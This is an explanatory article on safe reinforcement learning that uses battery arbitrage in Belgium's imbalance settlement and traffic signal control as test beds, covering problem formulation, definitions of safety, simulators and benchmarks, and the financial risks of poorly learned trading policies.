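# Energy arbitrage and traffic signal control as test beds for safe reinforcement learning

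## What are the two control problems, and when is a learned policy safe?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by rewarding the results of its actions, usually in a simulator, where mistakes do no harm. Safe RL also requires the trained controller to respect limits, avoid rare large losses, or do no worse than the conventional controller it would replace. Researchers test safe RL methods on toy worlds, simulated robots, and practical control problems such as energy arbitrage and traffic signal control. In energy arbitrage, the controller decides when to charge and discharge a battery so that its owner buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. Bad decisions lose money or wear out the battery. In traffic signal control, the controller decides which movements at an intersection get a green light and for how long. A bad decision here delays people and can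 put them at risk of a collision.

Both problems have the same mathematical form, a Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ the controller receives a state $s_t$, a short list of numbers describing the situation, and picks an action $a_t$ from a fixed set. The battery or the intersection then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the controller receives a reward $r_t$, a single number that scores the step. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, written $\pi$, and in recent work it is usually a neural network. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

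$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over random outcomes, such as prices or arriving cars, when policy $\pi$ picks the actions. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With a decision every two minutes and $\gamma = 0.999$, a euro earned an hour from now counts for 97 cents and a euro earned a day from now for 49. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the euro earned in an hour would count for 4 cents, and a battery controller would gain almost nothing by holding its charge for the evening peak.

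Many algorithms learn the policy indirectly. They estimate a Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and the best available actions from then on. The policy is then to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

### How a battery earns money by leaving its schedule

A power grid works only while production matches consumption. In Belgium, the grid operator, Elia, shares the job of balancing the two with companies called balance responsible parties. Each party files a schedule a day ahead for the power it will put into the grid and take out. Weather and customer behavior then cause deviations from the schedules, and Elia activates reserves to cover the remaining national gap. For every quarter-hour, Elia settles each party's deviation at the imbalance price.

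The imbalance price depends on the state of the whole system. Elia's *“Real-time price” design note II* (2025) sets out the rule that applied from 2020 to November 2024. When Belgium as a whole was short of power, the price equalled the marginal cost of the extra energy Elia activated, plus a surcharge meant to strengthen the signal during large, lasting imbalances. When Belgium had too much power, the price equalled the marginal price of reducing supply, minus the surcharge. Elia's newer formula includes a cap, a floor and a "deadband", which sets the imbalance price equal to a wholesale market price when the system is within 25 MW of balance.

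Arbitrage is possible because one price applies to deviations in both directions. Suppose a battery owner has scheduled nothing, the country is short of electricity, and the imbalance price is €300 per megawatt-hour (MWh). A wind farm that delivers 1 MWh less than it promised pays €300. If the battery discharges at 4 MW throughout the same quarter-hour, it delivers 1 MWh more than its owner promised, and Elia credits the owner with €300. According to Elia's *Imbalance invoice* page, the bill can be a credit note, depending on whether the party helped reduce the overall imbalance. Under dual pricing, the older alternative, surpluses and shortages settle at different prices, so a helpful deviation may earn less than the full amount.

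According to Elia's *Tariffs for maintaining and restoring the residual balance of individual access responsibles* (2023), the tariff exists to give each party an incentive to balance its own injections and withdrawals. But the single price also pays parties for being out of balance in the right direction. *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues, 2026) calls this practice implicit balancing and describes the operator as encouraging it. Germany uses single pricing but prohibits this kind of arbitrage, according to *Distributional Reinforcement Learning-based Energy Arbitrage Strategies in Imbalance Settlement Mechanism* (2024).

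The battery owner has to trade during the quarter-hour, but nobody knows the imbalance price until the quarter-hour ends. Elia publishes an indicative price every minute, which reaches the market about two minutes late. This price becomes more reliable as the quarter-hour goes on, but by then little time is left to trade.

### The battery as a decision process

Karimi Madahi, Gokhale and colleagues at Ghent University turned this into a decision problem in *Control Policy Correction Framework for Reinforcement Learning-Based Energy Arbitrage Strategies* (2024). Their controller acts every two minutes. Its state has five entries: the minute within the quarter-hour, the quarter-hour of the day, the month, the battery's state of charge (its stored energy as a share of its capacity) and the indicative imbalance price. The state includes the minute because an indicative price of €200 is more reliable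 at minute 13 than at minute 1.

The controller can charge at full power, stay idle, or discharge at full power. Leaving out intermediate power levels loses little profit. Wang and Zhang (2017), in *Energy Storage Arbitrage in Real-Time Markets via Reinforcement Learning*, proved for a simple battery model that the most profitable plan always runs the battery at its maximum rate or not at all, except when it becomes full or empty partway through a step. The proof assumes that the battery is too small to move the price. Karimi Madahi and colleagues assume the same, which is reasonable for one 4 MW battery but less so for hundreds of megawatts of batteries following the same signal.

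The reward is the negative of the energy cost:

$$r_t = -a_t \, \pi^{\text{imb}}_{\text{qh}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the power in megawatts, positive for charging and negative for discharging, and $\pi^{\text{imb}}_{\text{qh}}$ is the final imbalance price of the quarter-hour (the letter $\pi$ also denotes the policy). The controller therefore chooses its action using one price but is paid or charged at another. Multiplying the reward by the step length, 1/30 of an hour, converts it to euros.

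The state of charge changes according to

$$SOC_{t+1} = SOC_t + \left(\max(a_t,0)\,\eta_{\text{cha}} + \frac{\min(a_t,0)}{\eta_{\text{dis}}}\right)\frac{\Delta t}{C}$$

where $C$ is the battery's capacity, $\Delta t$ the length of the step, and the two $\eta$ terms are the charging and discharging efficiencies. The equation also cuts off any result below 0 or above 1.

The simulated battery has a power of 4 MW, a capacity of 8 MWh and a round-trip efficiency of 90%. If losses are split equally between charging and discharging, each has an efficiency of $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$. In this example, the battery is half full and the controller charges it during a quarter-hour that will settle at €50 per MWh. In one two-minute step, the battery draws $4 \times 1/30 = 0.133$ MWh from the grid, which costs €6.67. It stores 0.126 MWh of that, raising its state of charge from 50% to 51.6%. Discharging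 for one step later on delivers 0.133 MWh to the grid and lowers the state of charge by 1.76 percentage points. At a price of €200 per MWh, this earns €26.67. Because a tenth of the energy is lost in the round trip, a trade is profitable only if the selling price exceeds the buying price by more than about 11%, before accounting for battery wear.

The charging step earned a negative reward even though it was the right action, because all the profit came later. The learning algorithm has to link that profit back to the charge. Wang and Zhang ran into this problem when they used plain cash as the reward. Their simpler algorithm, which stored its Q-values in a table, charged too rarely and failed to make a profit on 2016 New England prices. They then scored each purchase and sale against a moving average of past prices, so that buying below the average earned an immediate positive reward, and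 the same algorithm made money. Karimi Madahi and colleagues kept the plain cash reward, and their neural networks still learned to trade profitably in simulation after 50,000 training episodes of one day each.

The usual baseline controller for a battery charges when the price is below one threshold, discharges when it is above a higher one, and otherwise waits. Karimi Madahi and colleagues set their thresholds at €11 and €179 per MWh, the first and third quartiles of Belgian imbalance prices in 2023. On test days from the same year, this controller earned €341 a day per MWh of capacity, while their best learned policy, before any safety correction, earned €451. But they had not tuned the thresholds for profit, and they call the controller rudimentary themselves. Bruninx and colleagues, who also simulate batteries with thresholds, optimised theirs on the previous year's prices. The €451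 result does not prove that the learned policy would beat thresholds tuned this way.

### The intersection as a decision process

Traffic engineers group movements at an intersection that can safely proceed together into phases, and all movements in a phase get green at the same time. North–south traffic going straight might form one phase, and left turns from the same two roads another. A controller that can only choose among these phases therefore cannot give green to two conflicting movements at once.

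A learned signal controller can still get the timing wrong. Once a phase turns green, it must stay green for a minimum time, because drivers need a moment to react and pedestrians need longer to cross. When it ends, a yellow interval warns approaching drivers, and then an all-red interval, also known as red clearance, holds every approach until the last vehicles have left the intersection. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022) notes that the US federal manual leaves much of this to engineering judgement. Individual states add their own requirements. Text that the committee NCUTCD (2004) approved for the manual gives about 3 to 6 seconds of yellow, with the longer values for faster roads, and in most cases no more than 6 seconds of red clearance. These seconds count against an algorithm that minimises waiting, but they help prevent crashes. FHWA, the US Federal Highway Administration,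 credits well-timed yellow intervals with 36–50% less red-light running and 8–14% fewer crashes.

A signal controller gets the state of the intersection from detectors. The most common are wire loops in the road surface, which register vehicles above them; cameras and radar units on poles also detect vehicles. In the literature survey that Chen and colleagues rely on, queue length is the most common input to learned signal controllers, at 38%, ahead of the current phase and the number of vehicles. A simulator supplies exact queue lengths, but with loops the queue has to be estimated from the vehicles that cross them. Two-thirds of the surveyed papers named no particular source for their data.

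In most of this work, the action is the next phase and its duration. The reward usually penalises queues, for instance $r_t = -\sum_l q_{l,t}$, where $q_{l,t}$ is the number of vehicles waiting in lane $l$. Some researchers instead penalise delay, the extra travel time compared with an empty road, which also captures vehicles that crawl without stopping. Both rewards typically leave out pedestrians. Of 160 papers in the survey, one accounted for them.

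A small example shows why the controller has to look beyond the next step. Three cars are still queuing on the north–south road, which has had green for its minimum time, and twelve are waiting on the east–west road. The controller decides every ten seconds. Suppose that a moving queue releases one car every two seconds, that yellow and all-red take a total of six seconds, during which no car passes, and that no more cars arrive. If the controller keeps north–south green, three cars leave and twelve remain. If it switches, it loses six seconds, two cars leave on the new green, and thirteen remain. Keeping the green gives the better immediate reward, −12 against −13. But in the next step, the controller that kept the green switches, loses six seconds, and ends with ten cars waiting, while the one that switched at once releases five more cars and ends with eight. Switching at once therefore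 gives the better total over the two steps, −21 against −22.

Learned policies compete with several conventional controllers at intersections:

- Fixed-time control repeats a preset plan, or rotates among a few plans by time of day. Engineers compute the plans from past traffic counts, so an unusual afternoon gets the usual timings.
- Actuated control adds detectors and simple rules. It extends a green while vehicles keep arriving, up to a maximum, and skips a phase for which nobody is waiting.
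- Max-pressure control compares queues on both sides of the intersection. The pressure of a movement is the queue upstream minus the queue on the road it leads into, and the controller gives green to the phase with the highest total.

The subtraction in max-pressure matters when the road ahead is filling up. If twelve cars want to go north into a street where nine are already queuing, the pressure is 3. If seven want to go east into a street where one is queuing, the pressure is 6, so the eastbound cars get the green even though their queue is shorter. The rule needs no training, but it needs queue measurements on the exit roads as well as the approaches. It is also harder to beat than a fixed plan, so the significance of any claimed improvement depends on which of these controllers the researchers compared against.

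### Three meanings of "safe"

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists five definitions of safety, from never entering a state that people have labelled unsafe to always being able to undo errors. For batteries and traffic signals, three requirements cover most of what researchers mean by safety.

The strictest is that the policy never breaks a hard limit. If $c(s_t,a_t)$ measures by how much an action would overstep the limit, then

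$$c(s_t, a_t) \le 0 \quad \text{for every step } t.$$

The Ghent battery must not fall below a 10% state of charge, a floor the researchers set to prolong its life. At the intersection, no phase may end before its minimum green has passed, and no new phase may begin before the yellow and all-red intervals have finished. These limits must hold every time, not just on average, so even one shortened all-red interval in a million is a violation. They are also the easiest limits to check, since a few lines of code can compare each proposed action with the rule before it takes effect.

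Other harms have no such line. As Karimi Madahi and colleagues observe, a car that drives too slowly is plainly different from one that hits pedestrians, but in energy trading a poor decision shades into a catastrophic one, and companies disagree about where. The second demand therefore puts a bound $b$ on a cost $C$ added up over a day or some other period:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] \le b \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{CVaR}_{0.05}(C) \le b$$

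The left-hand version limits the average cost. A decision process with such a limit is called a constrained Markov decision process. The right-hand version limits the conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst 5% of cases.

The average cost over all days and the average over only the worst days can give very different answers. On Easter Monday 2026, the Belgian imbalance price fell to −€15,000 per MWh for five quarter-hours, according to a market update from the company Elexys (2026). At a negative price the seller pays, so a 4 MW battery discharging through one of those quarter-hours would have lost €15,000. If a policy makes that mistake on one day in a thousand, it adds only €15 to the average daily cost, which a limit on the average may well allow. But it adds €300 to the average over the worst fifty of those thousand days, and an owner who cannot absorb a sudden loss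 should care about that figure. Bruninx and colleagues included both kinds of owner in their simulation. Their battery owners chose price thresholds by weighing expected profit against conditional value at risk. The risk-averse owners put a weight of 0.8 on the risk term, and the risk-neutral ones ignored it.

For the intersection, a bound on the average might limit the average number of times per day that drivers brake hard when the light changes. A bound on the tail might cap the average wait of the 5% of road users who wait longest at two minutes. The usual rewards do not prevent long individual waits by themselves, because they add up everyone's waiting time. One driver waiting five minutes on a side street counts the same as thirty drivers waiting ten seconds each.

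The third demand is that the learned policy do no worse than the baseline controller $\pi_0$:

$$J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_0)$$

A battery policy meets this requirement if it earns at least as much as the price thresholds would have earned on the same days, and a signal policy meets it if it causes no more delay than actuated control does with the same traffic. Because $J$ has to be estimated from a limited number of days, a careful version of the requirement is that the inequality holds with high probability, say 95%. The requirement is also only as strong as the baseline, so a city that already runs well-tuned actuated signals gains nothing from a guarantee that a policy will match a fixed-time plan.

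A policy can meet some of these demands and fail others. A policy that never uses the battery breaks no limits and loses no money on trades, but it earns less than a simple rule that charges below one price and discharges above another. A signal policy can respect every minimum green and clearance interval, beat actuated control on average delay, and still leave a single car waiting on a side street for most of the night.

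## Why is safe reinforcement learning tested on these two problems?

Researchers often test safe RL methods by having them balance a simulated pendulum or steady a simulated drone. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) used both tasks for their comparison in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Such tasks are quick to run and easy to repeat, but a crash does no harm and the conditions rarely change. In *Gym4ReaL*, Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025) object that popular RL simulators supply unlimited samples and make exploration harmless, while in practical tasks data is limited, conditions shift and exploration can do harm. Yeh, Li and colleagues (2023) add in *SustainGym* that toy environments generally lack realistic physical constraints.

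Testing on batteries and traffic signals addresses much of this criticism. The US National Science Foundation funds a University of Michigan project on safe and constrained RL "with provable guarantees". In their summary on the research site CPS-VO (2023), the researchers call traffic signal control their "motivating CPS application and evaluation platform". CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are physical equipment under computer control. The researchers want controllers that respect constraints in such complex environments. The Ghent battery group started with the application. Karimi Madahi and colleagues wanted a controller that trades well, and they turned to safe RL because an ordinary learned policy offers no guarantee in new situations.

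### How well the shared attractions hold up

The Ghent battery controller makes 720 decisions a day, and LemgoRL, the simulated intersection that Müller, Rangras and colleagues (2021) built in *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, requires one every second. With so many decisions, researchers can estimate a policy's average performance fairly quickly. But frequent decisions don't make rare events more common. According to Karimi Madahi and colleagues, Belgian imbalance prices in 2023 exceeded €1,000 per MWh with a probability of 0.04%, or about 14 quarter-hours in the year, so researchers have few cases from which to estimate how a policy behaves at such prices.

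The reward is easy to measure for a battery, since Elia settles it in euros, although the invoice leaves out battery wear. At an intersection it is less clear what to measure. A simulator can count queues exactly, but Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sim2Signal* that road agencies also care about emissions, safety and fairness. Somebody has to decide how much weight each goal gets. LemgoRL's reward has one adjustable weight for waiting vehicles and another for waiting pedestrians. Müller and colleagues suggest that a congested city could use these weights to make driving less attractive, which is a political choice that training cannot settle.

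Battery research also has better public data. Elia publishes its prices for anyone to download, whereas Müller and colleagues had to count the traffic at their intersection themselves, for 70 minutes during an afternoon rush hour.

Both problems are easy to simulate. The Ghent policy trained for 50,000 simulated days, or 137 years of trading. But its training set held only 240 distinct days, the first 20 of each month of 2023, so it went through each about 200 times on average. Repeating days in a simulator gives a policy more practice but not more variety. For traffic, the usual choice is SUMO, a free simulator that moves each vehicle separately. In a survey that Müller and colleagues cite, more than 70% of the papers on deep RL for traffic signals used it.

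Each problem also has a conventional controller to fall back on. If a learned trading policy goes wrong, the owner can go back to trading at price thresholds or leave the battery idle. A traffic signal can't be left idle, because cars keep arriving, but the city can restore the old signal program.

Explicit safety rules are perhaps the most convenient feature of these two problems. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024), limiting actions is straightforward, but keeping the resulting state of a power grid safe is the main difficulty, because voltages and power flows respond to an action in complicated ways. A lone battery mostly avoids this difficulty because one equation gives its next state of charge, so a program can tell in advance whether an action would breach the 10% floor. To check an action at an intersection,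 the program only needs to know which phase is green and how long it has been green.

Finally, errors in both problems cause real but usually bounded harm. A 4 MW battery can trade at most 1 MWh in a quarter-hour, so its loss in that time cannot exceed the price of 1 MWh, though that price can be extreme. If a program checks a signal policy's actions against rules, the policy's mistakes mostly waste people's time. Bounded harm matters for moving beyond simulation. Su and colleagues found that safe RL researchers rarely use real power equipment, and that the exceptions are mainly low-risk cases such as the energy management of buildings. A household battery is much closer to those cases than a transmission grid is.

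### Recorded prices can be replayed, recorded traffic cannot

The main difference between the two problems lies in what a recording is worth. For a small battery, the next state splits into a part that the controller cannot influence and a part that anyone can calculate. Let $x_t$ stand for the clock and the indicative price, and $b_t$ for the state of charge. Then

$$P(x_{t+1}, b_{t+1} \mid x_t, b_t, a_t) = P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t)\cdot \mathbf{1}\left[b_{t+1} = f(b_t, a_t)\right]$$

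The first factor does not contain the action $a_t$, because a small battery does not affect the price. The second factor is 1 if $b_{t+1}$ equals the state of charge from the battery equation, and 0 otherwise. A researcher can therefore take the prices from Elia's archive and compute everything else.

Suppose that two successive quarter-hours settled at €200 and €180 per MWh, and that the old controller waited for the second one to discharge 1 MWh, earning €180. A new policy, given the same indicative prices, would have discharged in the first quarter-hour, so its score is €200. Researchers can calculate this score without running the new policy because the price would have been the same or nearly the same under either policy.

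Replaying past data makes it much easier to check whether a policy does no worse than its baseline. A battery owner can run both controllers on the same past days and compare their profits before the new policy makes any trades. However, the comparison only covers prices that have already occurred. The 2023 prices were also calculated with a formula that Elia replaced in November 2024, so a policy that did well on them was tested under rules that no longer apply.

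At an intersection, the state does not split in this way. The number of cars waiting in lane $l$ follows

$$q_{l,t+1} = q_{l,t} + A_{l,t} - D_{l,t}(a_t)$$

where $A_{l,t}$ is the number of cars that arrive during the step and $D_{l,t}(a_t)$ the number that leave, which depends on the signal. Suppose that detectors recorded a 40-second green for the north–south road, at the end of which twelve cars were waiting on the east–west road. A new policy would have switched after 20 seconds. From that moment on, the recording describes a queue that would not have existed. It holds no measurement of how many cars would have cleared the intersection instead, or of when they would have reached the next one.

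The arrivals can be reused to some extent. Müller and colleagues counted cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians in five-minute periods and turned the counts into probabilities that a new road user appears in any given second. SUMO then simulates what happens to these road users. This works best for an isolated intersection. Where several signals stand in a row, the cars that leave one are the arrivals at the next, so a new policy upstream changes $A_{l,t}$ as well. Chen and colleagues similarly note that clearing congestion at one intersection may jam another.

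Learning on real streets would avoid the modelling problem, but Müller and colleagues reject this because RL has to make many decisions to learn, and the poor decisions of an untrained policy would cause unacceptable waits for road users. A signal policy therefore has to be shown to work in a simulator first, and any claim that it beats the existing controller depends on how realistically cars move in that simulator.

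### When batteries move the price

Replay also stops working for batteries once they are large or numerous enough to affect the price. Suppose Belgium is 60 MW short of power. If one 4 MW battery discharges, the country is still 56 MW short and the price barely moves. If 25 such batteries discharge together, their 100 MW turns the shortage into a 40 MW surplus. The imbalance price then follows the cost of reducing supply, and the owners may receive very little for their electricity or even have to pay. A replay would still credit all 25 with the high recorded price.

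*PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a different market, a simulation of 1,200 Belgian households with solar panels and batteries that trade with one another every 15 minutes. Some households followed a fixed schedule, charging between 11:00 and 15:00 and discharging between 18:00 and 22:00. A single household on this schedule gained about €1.13 a day, and a replay would have given the same gain for all 1,200. In the simulation, as more households adopted the schedule, their charging raised the midday price and their discharging lowered the evening price. At around 210 to 240 households, about a fifth of the community, the gain turned negative because the remaining price difference no longer covered energy losses and battery wear. The threshold would be different in Elia's imbalance settlement.

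Another of their experiments shows a less obvious failure. A network operator pays companies that control groups of batteries to relieve an overloaded power line. The learned policies earned more by scheduling charging that would increase the load on that line, which made the operator buy relief more often. With 24 companies, the share of hours in which the operator had to buy relief rose from 5.0% to 18.7%. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers calculated the relief needed without counting the added charging. Nobody could have foreseen this problem from an archive of past purchases, because the policies were creating new demand for the relief that the companies sold.

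To capture such effects, a simulator must calculate a new price after every round of bids, which takes far more computing than reading a number from a file. Pan and colleagues therefore moved the whole calculation onto graphics processors. They warn that their markets are simplified and that the learned policies do not predict how real traders would behave.

### What the standard test environments leave out

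Elia's open data is a price archive, so each research group has to add its own battery, baseline and test days. The minute-by-minute prices are also provisional, because Elia publishes them before validating them. Both factors make results from different groups hard to compare. For example, Karimi Madahi and colleagues trained their policy on the first 20 days of each month and tested it on the last days of the same months, which is an easier test than training on one year and trading in the next.

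SustainGym, a suite built by Yeh and colleagues, includes an electricity market with 33 generators and one 80 MWh battery, which has ten times the capacity of the simulated Ghent battery. Every five minutes, the battery controller sets the prices at which it would buy and sell. The simulated market operator then finds the cheapest way to meet demand across a congested network of 24 nodes, which determines the price and how much the battery trades. The battery can therefore move the price, which it cannot do in a replay. However, the network is a generic test case, not a model of a particular grid. The generators always bid their true costs, and no second learning battery competes for the same price gaps. The reward counts revenue and carbon emissions but not battery wear.

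Gym4ReaL, the suite by Salaorni and colleagues, does count the cost of battery wear. Its simulated battery serves a small local grid, heats up and ages. An episode ends when the battery wears out or the recorded data run out. A standard RL algorithm earned more on average than the simple rules, but its results varied widely between test episodes. That variation may matter more than the average to an owner who fears a bad month. Yet Salaorni and colleagues list risk-averse RL as a use for their currency-trading task but not for the battery task.

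Traffic signal researchers mostly use two simulators, SUMO and CityFlow, and several tools build on them. RESCO provides a fixed set of road networks, including some from Cologne and Ingolstadt, and baseline controllers for one of them. LibSignal lets the same controller run on either simulator. According to Al Rafi and colleagues, such tools standardise how researchers compare controllers but don't test whether a controller still works when conditions differ from those in training. They created their own benchmark, Sim2Signal, to address this, but it covers only vehicles.

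By default, the simulators also let a signal jump from any phase to any other, while real signal programs forbid many switches. When Al Rafi and colleagues applied rules like those used by US agencies to four networks from two US cities, several variants ruled out roughly 43% of the switches. A policy that learned without such rules may depend on switches that real signals forbid. Chen and colleagues noted in 2022 that most simulations also simplified traffic by giving all cars the same size and the same speed on an open road.

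LemgoRL fills in many of these gaps for one intersection in Lemgo, a medium-sized town in Germany. It simulates pedestrians, cyclists, trucks and scheduled buses, and uses the eight phases that traffic engineers designed for the site. The policy can only request a phase. A separate logic unit, which traffic engineers wrote with professional signal-planning software, checks each request and ignores it if, for example, pedestrians would not have had time to cross. *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses LemgoRL because the work required this degree of realism.

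This realism limits the scope. All the traffic comes from that one measured rush hour, so a policy trained on it is never exposed to quiet night-time traffic, and there is no neighbouring signal to coordinate with. The simulated controller also receives information that the real one lacked. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the intersection's sensors could not supply everything the policy needs and that the site would require additional cameras or radar.

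### Doubts about the choice

In traffic signal control, any two research groups can count the green lights that ended before their required minimum time and get the same number. Energy trading has no agreed list of violations, because companies disagree about which losses are unacceptable. Karimi Madahi and colleagues required their corrected policy to charge at prices below −€500 per MWh and discharge above €1,500, but note that other companies might choose different thresholds. A trading policy that counts as safe in one paper may therefore fail by another's standards, even if it makes identical trades. This makes arbitrage less useful for comparing safe RL methods across papers, though a single owner can still use it to test a policy against their own limits.

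Another doubt is that other equipment already prevents the worst actions. According to *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control* (2023), LemgoRL's logic unit makes it impossible for conflicting traffic flows to have green at the same time. A policy could request phases at random and never cause a collision that way. A clean safety record in LemgoRL therefore reflects the logic unit and is almost no evidence of what the policy has learned. The battery simulation offers similar protection because its equation cuts off any charge above 100% or below zero.

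This objection holds for hard limits but not for the other two meanings of safety, because blocking a bad request does not produce a good one. In the tests by Al Rafi and colleagues, a forbidden request leaves the current phase in place, so a policy that keeps requesting a forbidden switch delays traffic on the other roads instead of causing a crash. Similarly, the electronics in a battery do not stop a policy from selling at a ruinous price.

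The claim that success on these problems will carry over to more dangerous settings is harder to defend. Krasowski and colleagues explain that a method can guarantee safety only if it has a model of all the system's safety-relevant behaviour. That model is one equation for the battery's charge limits and a timetable for the signal's timing rules. Driverless cars and robots that work beside people, which Krasowski and colleagues list as safety-critical, have no model this simple. Methods that only discourage unsafe actions need no model, but Krasowski and colleagues consider them promising where an unsafe action does little damage. We would expect such a method to work on a small battery, so its success there gives little reason to trust it with a car.

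Even within the power sector, going from battery arbitrage to grid control is a large step. According to Su and colleagues, the hard part of controlling a grid is keeping the next state safe, and trading a single battery for profit doesn't involve that problem. The stronger case for the two test beds is that their conditions can change. Yeh and colleagues found that realistic shifts, such as new patterns of demand, can significantly reduce the performance of standard RL algorithms, and tests on a pendulum with fixed physics cannot reveal that weakness.

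Running the same safe RL method on both problems would be one way to find out how far results generalise, but no published study appears to have done so. The two literatures are largely separate. Neither SustainGym's five tasks nor Gym4ReaL's six include a traffic signal, and the signal benchmarks contain no batteries. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) comes closest. It used a language model to write reward functions and tested them in four domains, including traffic signals and power grid operation, but its method is not safe RL and its grid task is not arbitrage. Removing or altering parts of the method reduced its gain by an average of 6.0% on traffic signals and 57.7% on the power grid, so the signal results alone would have been a poor guide to which parts mattered on the grid.

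## What can a bad battery-trading policy cost?

A bad trading policy mainly costs the battery's owner money. It can also wear out the battery early, and when many batteries react to the same price at once, the grid operator and its other customers bear part of the cost.

### Trading losses at rare prices

Karimi Madahi and colleagues mapped what their learned policy would do at each combination of price and state of charge, for several months and times of day. Most of the map looked sensible. But in November at 10:00, the policy idled or charged across a large region above €1,000 per MWh, where it should have sold. In January at 20:00, it discharged in some states below −€400 per MWh, so the owner would have paid to supply electricity. Prices above €1,000 were so rare in 2023 that waiting for a higher one would seldom have paid off.

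The same policy was profitable on the test days, when it beat the price thresholds and earned 9% more than a simpler learning algorithm. But if the 4 MW battery charges for a quarter-hour at €1,000 per MWh, it buys 1 MWh for €1,000 when it could have sold 1 MWh for the same price, so the mistake costs €2,000. That is more than half of an average day's profit, which was about €3,600 for this policy and €3,700 after the researchers corrected its errors.

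If the policy charged through all of the roughly 14 quarter-hours a year with such prices, the loss as a share of annual profit would be

$$\frac{14 \times 2{,}000}{365 \times 3{,}700} = \frac{28{,}000}{1{,}350{,}500} \approx 2\%$$

The calculation assumes that the price is exactly €1,000 each time, that the battery always has enough charge to sell and enough room to buy, and that the test days are typical of the year. It also omits the value of the energy that the mistake leaves in the battery. If the owner later sells that energy at €100 per MWh, the loss per mistake falls to about €1,800.

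A policy could therefore be wrong every time the price exceeded €1,000 and still earn 98% of what it should. Nobody would notice the 2% loss in the average profit, since the choice of learning algorithm affected profit more. Testing on more days adds few examples of these prices. The 65-day Ghent test set would contain two or three quarter-hours above €1,000 on average. Extreme prices also tend to come in runs, so a test set of this size could easily have none.

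The 2% figure is a poor guide to years with more extreme prices. When the Belgian price fell to −€15,000 for five quarter-hours on Easter Monday 2026, a nearly full 4 MW battery that discharged throughout would have cost its owner €75,000, or about 20 days' average profit. Moderately negative prices may matter more in an ordinary year. In 2023, prices were below −€200 for 3% of the time, or over 1,000 quarter-hours. If a tenth of those were at −€400 and the policy discharged in each of them instead of charging, the owner would be €800 worse off each time, or about €84,000 a year, three times as much as in the example with high prices.

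The policy made some of its errors at ordinary prices. On 29 September 2023, it charged at about €130 per MWh between 8:15 and 8:30, then idled until 10:00 while the price was around €70 and sometimes fell to −€20. It therefore had less energy to sell when prices rose between 10:00 and 12:00.

### Why the value estimates fail

The errors at rare prices come from the way the algorithm estimates Q-values. After each simulated step, it moves its estimate for the action just taken towards a target:

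$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1}, a)$$

The target is the reward from the step plus the network's highest Q-value in the next state, discounted. In common states, experience corrects bad estimates. If an action's Q-value is too high, the policy takes that action again, receives less reward than predicted, and the estimate falls.

The network has little experience to learn from in rare states. If the 240 training days were typical of 2023, they contained about nine quarter-hours above €1,000, perhaps none of them at 10:00 in November. The network has to extrapolate the Q-values for such a state from what it learned at other prices and times. Researchers call a state out-of-distribution if it was rare or absent in the training data.

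A small error in an estimated Q-value can make the policy choose the wrong action, because a Q-value covers the rest of the day and not just one step. At the start of an average day, the discounted profit still to come is roughly €2,600. Charging instead of discharging for one two-minute step at €1,000 per MWh lowers this by only about €240, if leftover energy later sells for €100 per MWh. Suppose the true Q-values are €2,600 for discharging, €2,480 for idling and €2,360 for charging, but the network overestimates charging by €300. Charging then has the highest estimate, €2,660, so the policy buys energy when it should sell.

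Taking the maximum in the target makes this worse. The highest estimate is often the one with the largest upward error, and the algorithm carries that inflated value back to earlier states. Karimi Madahi and colleagues attribute the strange actions on their map to this overestimation.

Even perfect estimates would not prevent every large loss, because the algorithm maximises the average return. Suppose a trade gains €100 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses €5,000 in the remaining case. It earns €49 on average, so the policy makes the trade rather than doing nothing.

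### Missed deliveries and broken rules

The battery in the Ghent simulation takes part in no other market, so the simulation leaves out the money an owner can lose by failing to deliver electricity sold in advance. If an owner sold 1 MWh for €100 the day before, and the policy has emptied the battery by the time delivery is due, the owner has to pay the imbalance price for the missing energy. At €1,000 per MWh, the owner loses €900 on the sale.

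Battery owners who sell reserve power to the grid operator can face sanctions for failing to supply it. Netbeheer Nederland's *Codewijzigingsvoorstel beperking regelsnelheid passief meeregelen*, a rule change the Dutch grid operators proposed in March 2025, includes industry comments on plans to reform these sanctions. TenneT, the national operator, intended to tie them to the volume a provider failed to deliver. National rules on the trading itself also differ, so a policy that does what Belgium encourages would break the rules in Germany.

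### Wear and the battery management system

Each cycle of charging and discharging ages a battery. The Ghent reward does not include this cost, so a policy can learn to make any trade whose price gap covers the energy losses. At full power, the simulated battery could complete about six full cycles a day. If a battery of this size costs €2 million and lasts 6,000 cycles, each cycle uses up €333 of its value, or about €42 per MWh of capacity. A trade that earns less than this loses money even though the day's accounts show a profit. At six cycles a day, the battery would wear out in under three years.

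Frequent switching between charging and discharging can also significantly shorten a battery's life, according to *Distributional Reinforcement Learning-based Energy Arbitrage Strategies in Imbalance Settlement Mechanism*, and its method limits the number of cycles per day. Rapid switching can also heat the battery and make it less efficient, as the Ghent group found on a home battery.

A controller's earnings are a poor guide to whether it stays within the battery's limits. Ghione, Randazzo and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Battery Storage Scheduling*, compared controllers for a battery that stores surplus solar power. Their learned controller caused 74% fewer violations while the battery was in use than a conventional controller that plans ahead from forecasts, yet their economic performance differed by less than 1%.

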